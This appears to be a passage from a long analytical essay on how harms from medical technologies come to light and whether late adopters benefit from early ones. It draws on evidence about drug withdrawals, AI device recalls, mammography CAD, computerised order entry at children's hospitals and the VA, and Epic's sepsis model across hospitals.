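Knowing about a harm doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act on it. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the world literature for medicines that at least one country had withdrawn. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the reaction was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three years. Withdrawal did not follow any faster when the first report came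 sooner. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

African countries withdrew fewer of these products than countries elsewhere, and usually took longer to do so after the first report than European or North American countries. Onakpoya and colleagues note that regulators in many African countries license imported drugs that others have assessed in other populations. A late-adopting hospital is in a similar position. Some of these drugs may never have been sold in African countries, which would explain part of the gap in withdrawals. But the long delays suggest that published evidence is of limited use to an authority without the means to follow it up.

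In 71 per cent of the withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. The most common reason for withdrawal was liver damage, which a doctor may well connect with a new drug when an otherwise healthy patient develops it. A drug that slightly raises the rate of a common illness would seldom prompt a case report. The list of withdrawn drugs therefore probably overrepresents harms that are visible in a single patient, and delays may be longer than this record suggests for harms that are harder to detect.

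Faster drug approval may mean that more harms surface only after patients start taking a drug. According to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up FDA review later acquired a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that the researchers could not establish that the law caused the increase.

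### How long it takes with AI devices

The record for AI devices is shorter. Nearly all of them reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but not to test it prospectively on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3 per cent, counting each recall of the same device separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

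Most AI devices are recent, and a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall after five years by 2024, so the raw figures overstate the share of recalls that come early. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices with no recall after a given time, which was 96.6 per cent after one year, 93.5 per cent after three and 91.8 per cent after five. By these estimates, 3.4 per cent of devices had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6 per cent a year in the next two years, and 0.9 per cent a year in the two after that. A hospital that bought each device a year after clearance would have avoided about two fifths of the first recalls over five years. This is decent evidence that a short wait helps with the faults that lead to recalls.

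Waiting would not have spared the hospital every known problem, because 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The count also leaves out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so it may miss some faults that were found and fixed.

The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. That fits the idea that manufacturers who test less before sale leave more faults for hospitals to find. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible explanation, based on the model, is that listed companies sell to more hospitals, so their devices get more use and their faults have more chances to come to light. The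 study did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices approved by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. The researchers searched for each device by name in the FDA's adverse event reports and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. Searching by name may have missed some reports, but a hospital that ran the same search before buying would have found no warning about those 22 devices.

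The most frequently reported problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected. Such problems depend on how staff work, so one hospital's experience may be a poor guide to another's.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) shows how long a fault can stay hidden when no single case reveals it. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. The FDA approved it in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008, after Medicare raised its payment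 for CAD in 2002, they were using it for 74 per cent of the screening mammograms of Medicare patients.

The first large review of CAD in ordinary practice came nine years after approval, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health. In that review, a team led by Joshua Fenton at the University of California, Davis, studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that introduced CAD during that time, the share of women called back for more tests rose from 10.1 to 13.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about 20 per cent, while the rate of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

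In breast screening, radiologists routinely call women back and then clear them. They called back about 101 of every 1,000 women before CAD and 132 after it, including those who had cancer, and nobody could pick out the 31 extra women. But a facility that kept its own figures could have seen the rise. By the same kind of calculation as for the ward deaths, it would have needed about 1,700 mammograms from before CAD and 1,700 from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The seven facilities each read about 250 mammograms a month with CAD, so collecting the second 1,700 would have taken about seven months.

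It was much harder to find out whether CAD helped radiologists catch more cancers. Only about 5 women in 1,000 had breast cancer, and the facilities using CAD saw 156 women with the disease during the study. Radiologists there caught 84.0 per cent of cancers with CAD and 80.4 per cent before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fenton's team estimated that a reliable answer would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD. No single hospital could have collected that many in a reasonable time, so researchers needed registries that pooled records from many places.

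Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it. They correctly cleared 91.6 per cent of healthy women with CAD and 91.4 per cent without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

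False alarms rose with CAD in Fenton's data but not in Lehman's. Fenton's team studied an earlier product in its first years of use, so both findings could be right for their time. A study published in 2011 also found more false alarms and no gain in the share of cancers caught, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. A more worrying result in Lehman's paper is that 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without. Radiologists may pay less attention to areas that the software leaves unmarked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about these figures because they come from a subgroup analysis.

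The seven-year rule would not have helped with CAD. A clinic that applied it would have bought the software in 2005, two years before Fenton's study and ten years before Lehman's. The evidence also had little effect once it was public. According to Radiology Business, 91.4 per cent of American facilities with digital mammography used CAD in 2008 and 92.3 per cent in 2016. The researchers who collected these figures suggested that radiologists may not have known about or accepted the negative studies, and that many thought CAD useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits. Payment for CAD presumably also made it easier to keep.

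These results apply to the CAD programs of the 2000s, not to the newer AI systems for reading mammograms. But comparisons of patients' outcomes with and without the software are still rare. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, and researchers have tested three of them on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

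## What later hospitals learned from earlier installations of computerised ordering

Drugs and mammography software give a fair idea of how long a harm takes to surface. Computerised order entry offers the closest thing to a test of whether the next buyer does better once a harm has surfaced. Doctors order drugs, tests and treatments on a computer instead of on paper, and the software can check for wrong doses or known allergies. Between 2002 and 2007, three American children's hospitals installed the same company's system, and each later counted its deaths.

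### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerised ordering over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children whom other hospitals had sent there for specialist care in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. Of the 1,394 who arrived before, 39 died (2.80 per cent). Of the 548 who arrived after, 36 died (6.57 per cent); at the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjusting for other risk factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

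Those five months ran from October to March, so winter illness could have caused some of the deaths. But the rise persisted when the researchers compared matching five-month periods, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). They also acknowledged that their design could not establish causation and that transferred children are an unusual group.

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system about a year after Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, studied all 2,533 admissions to the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. The death rate fell from 4.22 to 3.46 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, the group most similar to Pittsburgh's patients, it fell from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent.

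Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford began using computerised ordering in November 2007. A team led by Christopher Longhurst, the hospital's head of clinical computing, compared about 80,000 discharges before the change with about 17,000 in the 18 months after, measuring deaths against the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals. The hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports that adjusted mortality fell by 20 per cent, or about 36 fewer deaths over the 18 months.

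| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went live | October 2002 | Late 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | All intensive care admissions | All inpatients except obstetric |
| Number | 1,942 | 2,533 | 97,495 |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Deaths before (unadjusted) | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Deaths after (unadjusted) | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |

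Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Longhurst, reports that all three were customers of the Cerner Corporation of Kansas City. Different vendors therefore can't explain the different results, though Stanford had altered the product a great deal.

The patients differ much more than the software. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts compared the first two studies and called them "almost non-comparable". Still, Seattle's figures can rule out a rise in deaths like Pittsburgh's among transferred children, although the study was too small to detect a slight increase. Its percentages for these children correspond to 12 deaths among 125 before the change and 10 among 159 after it. If their death rate had risen in the same proportion as Pittsburgh's, about 36 of the 159 would have died.

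The Stanford result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The confidence interval for the 20 per cent fall runs from 0.8 to 40 per cent, so it only just excludes no change. The hospital was also changing its intensive care staffing, introducing rapid response teams and starting a residency programme for nurses, and Longhurst himself called the result a correlation. He told Healthcare Innovation that medication harm, which hospitals usually buy such systems to reduce, had already been very low and did not change significantly. It is reasonable to conclude that Stanford avoided a rise on Pittsburgh's scale, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from the software.

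### What went wrong in Pittsburgh

Before October 2002, Pittsburgh's doctors could write orders for a sick child who was still on the way. With the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered her. Each order then took 10 to 20 clicks, whereas writing one by hand had taken a few seconds, as study co-author Joseph Carcillo explained in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). While a pharmacist was processing an order, the doctor could not enter another for the same patient. Nurses, who had previously taken urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed, now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

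The hospital also lacked working order sets for these patients. An order set is a prepared list of the usual orders for a condition, which a doctor can enter at once. Without them, staff entered the orders for a child in crisis one by one, away from the bedside, on computers that sometimes froze. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007) reports that the clinicians had trained three months before the rollout, and its reviewer was surprised both by that gap and by the rollout taking six days.

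Several of the changes at the Pittsburgh hospital were its own decisions and had little to do with the program. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list five changes that came in together. Only one was computerised ordering, and another was dispensing drugs from a central pharmacy instead of a nearby satellite. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, praised the Pittsburgh doctors for publishing, said such problems were far from unique to their hospital, and drew attention to organisation and workflow as well as the technology.

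Carcillo put more of the blame on the product, which he said was designed for general wards, not for children in intensive care. He doubted that anyone could use such systems safely for patients who need drugs quickly. Seattle's intensive care results, published a few months later, are evidence against this, but the product may still have been dangerous in intensive care unless a hospital found ways round its problems.

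The distinction matters to a late buyer. A supplier can correct a program once and send the correction to every customer, but if the danger lies in where the pharmacy is and who may open the drug cabinet, each new hospital has to work out the problem for itself.

The harm was also easy to miss from inside the hospital. A month before Han's paper appeared, *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005) described a successful installation at what The Hospitalist identifies as the same Pittsburgh hospital. The hospital said that medication errors had halved, according to Health Imaging's *Cerner to make EHR a reality at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh*. Han's findings and the hospital's claim could both be true, since a correct drug that arrives too late need not count as a medication error.

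Deaths among transferred children rose from three a month to about seven. Longhurst says the whole rise came in the first three months. Someone counting those deaths could have noticed the rise within the first winter, but it did not surface until December 2005, more than three years after the system went live.

### How the lesson reached Seattle and Stanford

Learning from published reports can't fully explain why the first of the three hospitals suffered, the second was safe and the third benefited, because Seattle went live two years before Pittsburgh's results were in print.

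Before the Seattle hospital switched on its system, its leaders worked with Pittsburgh's to identify what had gone wrong there, as Del Beccaro and colleagues describe. Seattle then prepared order sets, kept a way of getting drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking to each other face to face. Each measure addressed a problem Pittsburgh had encountered. The Seattle team considered these lessons essential to its own result.

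They may be right, but one hospital's success isn't enough to show it. The Seattle hospital had a different pharmacy and different habits, so it might have had a smoother start anyway. Its preparation was also less thorough than the story implies. Leu, Morelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Systematic update of computerized physician order entry order sets* that the hospital produced its 2003 order sets in an ad hoc, opportunistic way.

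Stanford had the Pittsburgh paper when its project began in January 2006, a month after publication. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that the board received a dashboard of 32 indicators, which included mortality because of Pittsburgh. In Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), he said that the staff planned for 18 months and ran the new system alongside the paper one before relying on it. They also borrowed people from other children's hospitals and met every six months with 15 that used the same system.

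According to that interview, for six months after Stanford went live, staff could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough to order through the computer, so they left those orders on paper. Pittsburgh had a very similar problem with children in transit five years earlier, using the same supplier's product. The obstacle was still there, but Stanford knew to look for it and kept the old method available, which was probably what mattered for those babies.

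Speed of rollout is hard to single out as the cause. Stanford also switched the whole hospital at once, the "big bang" approach. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles tried the same thing and failed in early 2003, when its doctors refused to use the system, according to InformationWeek's *University of Kentucky HealthCare Revamps Order Sets*. Planning and testing beforehand seem to have mattered more than speed.

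General written advice was available before Pittsburgh began its installation. California HealthCare Foundation's *A Primer On Physician Order Entry* (2000) has a chapter on the lessons of the pioneers. Deaths in Pittsburgh still rose, though staff there may not have read it. Seattle got a narrower and more useful account of how one product worked in one kind of ward, from the people who had worked there.

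That kind of help is scarce. Longhurst pointed out that if only a tenth of hospitals have a system, there are not enough experienced people to install it in the rest at once. In his experience, children's hospitals share more than adult hospitals do.

None of the three hospitals was a late adopter, either. *Early adopters of computerized physician order entry in hospitals* (Teufel, Kazley and Basco, 2009) found that only 6 per cent of paediatric inpatient units used computerised ordering in 2003. In 2008 about 9 per cent of American general hospitals had a basic electronic record system that included computerised drug ordering. The three hospitals show that well-connected specialist centres can learn from a neighbour within a year, but they are poor evidence that an eighty-bed hospital buying during a national rush could do the same.

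### Errors that years of use did not expose

Years of use do not by themselves bring a system's faults to light. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a product used at a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia from 1997 to 2004. Its first version dated from the late 1960s, according to Chin's *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (2005). The researchers interviewed staff, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 of the junior doctors who entered most of the orders. They found 22 ways the software helped cause medication errors, which they described as previously unexplored.

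Some of these risks are hard to imagine before seeing them. The ordering screen listed drugs in the units the pharmacy found convenient to stock. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 milligrams and the pharmacy kept 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10, and some doctors took that for the normal dose. In the survey, 73 per cent said they had used the display in the past three months to work out a low dose of an unfamiliar drug. A more ordinary risk was that it was easy to order for the wrong patient, because seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens and the patient's name did not appear on every one.

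Another problem came from using paper charts and computerised ordering side by side. Doctors had to renew antibiotics after three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which they seldom opened because they ordered on the computer. Of those surveyed, 83 per cent had seen a patient's antibiotics lapse by accident.

Most of the junior doctors had run into these problems and reported them readily once a sociologist asked. A doctor who misread the dose screen would not have seen it as a software failure. In the earlier model's terms, the system was heavily used but only a very small share of its failures was recognised, and that share rose little over seven years at this hospital.

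The study quickly drew objections, which Chin reported. The supplier pointed out that it no longer sold the product, and that the product's successor had fixed many of the faults. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital, whose own work had found that computerised ordering cut medication errors by up to 80 per cent, complained that the researchers never measured whether errors rose or fell overall. His complaint is fair, and the study does not show that paper was safer. Koppel agreed that newer systems had fewer of these problems, but said they had introduced new kinds of error, which he had seen at other hospitals.

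For *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry*, Simon, Keohane and colleagues (2013) visited five Massachusetts community hospitals of 100 to 300 beds that had installed commercial systems between 2006 and 2009, and interviewed 24 of their staff. One doctor said it was much easier to order for the wrong patient on a computer than on paper, and that drug interaction warnings appeared so often that everyone ignored them. At two hospitals, nurses worried about losing information because some doctors still wrote on paper. Nurses also found urgent orders on the computer that nobody had mentioned to them.

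Koppel's paper had described the wrong-patient problem before any of the five hospitals went live, and hospitals in Seattle and Pittsburgh had already learned that doctors must keep talking to nurses. The five still ran into both problems, though some had expected to deal with side effects.

Simon and colleagues give two reasons why the earlier experience was of limited use. Many early adopters were academic centres or had written their own software, so a community hospital with a purchased product had few similar predecessors to learn from. Many suppliers' contracts also tried to stop customers from sharing the faults they found, including screenshots of displays that appeared to have caused errors. These contract restrictions were deliberate, and a regulator or a large enough group of buyers could remove them.

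Even so, none of the people interviewed wanted to go back to paper. Medical Xpress' *Computer order entry systems reduce preventable adverse drug events* (2012) reports that a companion study found fewer preventable injuries from drugs after the change. In the article, Bates recommends that hospitals consult others that have already switched and track their own problems afterwards.

### Did later installations go better on average?

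Results from a single hospital can only show what is possible. If lessons accumulated and spread, hospitals that installed computerised ordering later should have gained more from it on average.

Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of adult wards, intensive care units and whole hospitals in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*. Compared with paper, computerised ordering was associated with 53 per cent fewer preventable drug injuries in the six studies that measured them, and 54 per cent fewer medication errors across 16 studies. They found no link between the size of the reduction in errors and either a study's publication date or whether the hospital had bought its system or written its own. This is only weak evidence against the idea that later hospitals learned from earlier ones, because a moderate trend could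 easily go undetected in 16 studies, most of them simple before-and-after comparisons. No two studies examined the same commercial product, so the review could not track how results with one system changed as its customers learned.

A much larger study is more favourable to later adoption. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, related the features of hospitals' electronic record systems to deaths within 30 days, from 2008 to 2013. Their sample covered 3,249 hospitals and patients aged 65 or over with any of 15 common conditions (UCSF, *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds*, 2018).

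Each function that a hospital already had in 2008 was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, and each further year of experience with that function was associated with a rate 0.09 points lower. The average hospital started with 5.7 functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions, according to MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates*. These figures imply that its death rate would initially have been about 0.63 points higher than that of a hospital with no functions, and would then have fallen by about 0.51 points a year, closing the gap in about 15 months.

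Hospitals with more functions in 2008 had higher death rates than those with fewer, but the study did not observe deaths rising after installation. The common summary, that mortality first rises and then falls, therefore goes a little beyond the data. The software may have caused the higher death rates, as in Pittsburgh, or hospitals that bought early may have differed in some way that the risk adjustment missed. The later decline is easier to trust because it comes from comparing hospitals with their own past.

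Each function that hospitals added during the study was associated with a drop of 0.21 points per year, with no sign of an initial penalty. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained more than the others. This would be expected if the software and the knowledge of how to install it had improved by the time these hospitals bought. But a hospital adding its seventh function has already learned from the first six, so the gain may come more from its own experience than from that of other hospitals. The researchers also suggested that a new record system might be a small hospital's first big quality project in years and prompt other improvements, whereas teaching hospitals had been running such projects all along and had less room to improve.

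Each hospital still has to set up even a mature product. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug-safety rules, with made-up patients and unsafe orders that should trigger a warning. With every alert turned on, it caught 94 per cent of the unsafe orders. The 358 hospitals that had it installed between 2017 and 2019 averaged between 61 and 69 per cent, depending on the year. In 2018 the lowest score was 24 per cent and the highest was 100. The company that supplied a hospital's record system accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores.

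Two of the five researchers work for the firm that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in finding that the fault lies with its customers. Some of the gap between hospitals' systems and the full product is also deliberate. Stanford, for example, left drug-interaction warnings switched off for doctors and sent them to pharmacists, because doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them. That can hardly explain why the average hospital in 2018 got no warning for 19 per cent of orders that could have killed the patient, all of which the full product caught. These hospitals could draw on decades of experience with such checks elsewhere, but an unknown share of the checks was turned off.

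### A late purchase by an experienced buyer

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres, was among the pioneers of computerised records and had written its own system, which had included ordering since the 1990s. In 2018 it agreed to replace this with a commercial system from Cerner, which had also supplied the three children's hospitals, in a contract worth up to $10 billion. By then Cerner had been selling hospital systems for decades, and the American military had started installing the same one the year before. The VA therefore had more earlier installations to learn from, and more experience of its own, than most buyers.

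The first site, in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020. In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the system had sent more than 11,000 orders for specialist appointments, laboratory tests and other services to a queue that staff did not know existed. The software put orders there when it could not match them to a valid destination, and it did not warn the doctors who had placed them. The department's own reviewers found about 150 cases of harm to patients. According to the inspector general, the supplier had not told the department about the queue.

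In 2024 the inspector general reported a second fault. The new system was sending wrong information about patients' drugs and allergies to a database it shared with the old system, which most of the department's hospitals still used. If a veteran treated in Spokane then visited one of those hospitals, its software would check new prescriptions against a faulty record. The inspector general estimated that about 250,000 veterans were at risk.

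The department stopped further installations in April 2023, when five medical centres were using the new system. Over the next two years it added only a centre near Chicago that it runs jointly with the military. It planned to resume in 2026 with four sites in Michigan.

If the department had waited, another customer could perhaps have warned it about the fault in the queue, which was part of a product with many customers, as Pittsburgh warned Seattle. Waiting would not have brought a warning about the fault in the drug records, because no other customer was feeding them into the department's old system.

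## Why one hospital's findings may not hold at another, or after an update

Prediction software can run into local problems like the VA's at any hospital, because its accuracy depends on the hospital's patients, laboratory and doctors as well as on the program. A finding transfers if it also holds at another site or on another version of the software. When a finding doesn't transfer, a late adopter can read everything early users have published and still be wrong about its own wards.

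The public record on Epic's sepsis model is useful for studying whether findings from one hospital hold at another, or after an update. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the model since 2018, outsiders have tested it at many of them, and Epic has replaced it once.

### Two measurements of the same model

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a formula with fixed weights, the same for every customer. Every 15 minutes, it calculated a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's records, including laboratory results and drugs. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

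Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, began using the model and then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, finding an AUROC of 0.63. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the team knew of no earlier published independent validation when it published this result in June 2021, three years after the release.

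Doctors and nurses see the model's warnings, not its AUROC. The number of warnings depends on the alert threshold, which is the score at which the software issues one. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, was 33 per cent. It gave warnings in 6,971 stays altogether, so its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are right, was 12 per cent. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms.

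Epic disputed the conclusions. It argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors had missed, Healthcare IT News reported. It also said that hospitals have to validate and tune the model before they switch it on, according to Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021). The advice about tuning was sound, but it made the model's safety depend on work that a small hospital may be unable to do.

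The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the illness from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and dropped any score that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic measured how well the model agreed with doctors who had recognised sepsis, and a hospital buys such a tool to find the cases that doctors miss.

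A later Michigan study suggests that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already believed. The researchers suspected that some of its inputs, such as antibiotics, already reflected clinicians' suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). When they counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Staff would have had trouble noticing this on a ward, because a nurse who gets a sepsis warning about a patient already on antibiotics for suspected sepsis will probably conclude that the software works.

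Some hospitals had better results. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that measured an AUROC of 0.83 and found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced warnings based on the model. But the study's researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had. A hospital that pays more attention to sepsis also diagnoses milder cases, which lowers the death rate among its sepsis patients even if it saves no more lives.

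### Sicker patients, worse predictions

In the study of nine networked hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers show that two hospitals where 12 per cent of patients had sepsis scored 0.54 and 0.56, while the two that reached 0.72 had rates of 4.0 and 4.8 per cent. The likely reason is that sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very ill.

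Early evidence can also be too pessimistic, because university hospitals do most of the testing and take many of the sickest patients. A small hospital that expected Michigan's 0.63 on its own wards might have seen better results.

A sepsis model can give a larger share of false alarms at one hospital than at another, even with the same error rates, because that share depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of sepsis patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. If 71 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives 43 correct warnings and 93 false ones, so its predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is 31 per cent. If only 22 have sepsis, it gives 13 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and the predictive value drops to 12 per cent. Staff at the second hospital therefore have much more reason to ignore the warnings.

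Houston's public hospital system, Harris Health, switched on version 1 in December 2022, about 18 months after Michigan published. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. The hospitals used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Within six hours of a warning, sensitivity was 14.7 per cent and predictive value was 7.6 per cent. Of the 2,253 sepsis patients who got a warning at some point, half got it after the sepsis had set in.

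The model added little to doctors' own judgement in Ann Arbor, and it added little in Houston too. The Michigan findings were already public by then. The rest of the country knows about the Houston results because Harris Health collected its own figures, but starting later did not spare it any of the problems Michigan had already found.

### Who does the checking

Other Epic clinical tools besides the sepsis model also disappointed in outside tests. This table compares Epic's own AUROC with the results Patel and colleagues collected for the five tools with more than one study.

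| Epic's tool | Epic's figure | Average in outside tests | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The tools' performance varies a good deal around these averages. The deterioration tool scored 0.63 on one group of 500 Covid patients. At Duke, the readmission tool was useful at a community hospital (0.76) but close to guessing for 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital (0.51). The averages may also be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish dull or embarrassing results.

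Most of the testing took place at university centres such as Michigan, Yale, Duke, Stanford and Vanderbilt. A few public hospitals, including Denver Health, took part, but Patel and colleagues name no small independent hospital.

Health software has long had this problem. In 2006 Basit Chaudhry and colleagues reviewed 257 studies of health information technology in the Annals of Internal Medicine. About a quarter came from four academic institutions that had written their own systems. Only nine studies evaluated the kind of multi-purpose commercial system that most other hospitals would have to buy. The reviewers found benefits, including fewer medication errors, but could not tell whether other institutions would get them.

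Evidence about Epic's tools is more useful to a small hospital than those early studies were, because the hospital runs the same program as Yale. But it has no test of that program on patients and routines like its own.

### A better model with a local scale

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before Michigan's paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. Version 2 uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic says did not exist when it developed the first model. It is also a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and each customer can retrain it on its own patients' data.

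*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. Version 1 ran silently for comparison.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test began | Nov 2024 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Oct 2023 |
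| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, but performance still differed between sites.

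The row of scores shows why a hospital can't use another's threshold. If all four hospitals wanted to catch 60 per cent of cases, a patient with a score of 20 would set off a warning only at Michigan. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many patients whom its own threshold of 14 catches, while Emory's staff would have had many extra alarms if they had used Michigan's. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this mistake, because it measures only how well the model ranks sick patients above well ones. If every score at a hospital were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold from elsewhere would fail.

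The best threshold can also differ within a single institution. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, ran its own retrained version silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms for patients overall, while the best threshold for those admitted through the emergency department was 18.

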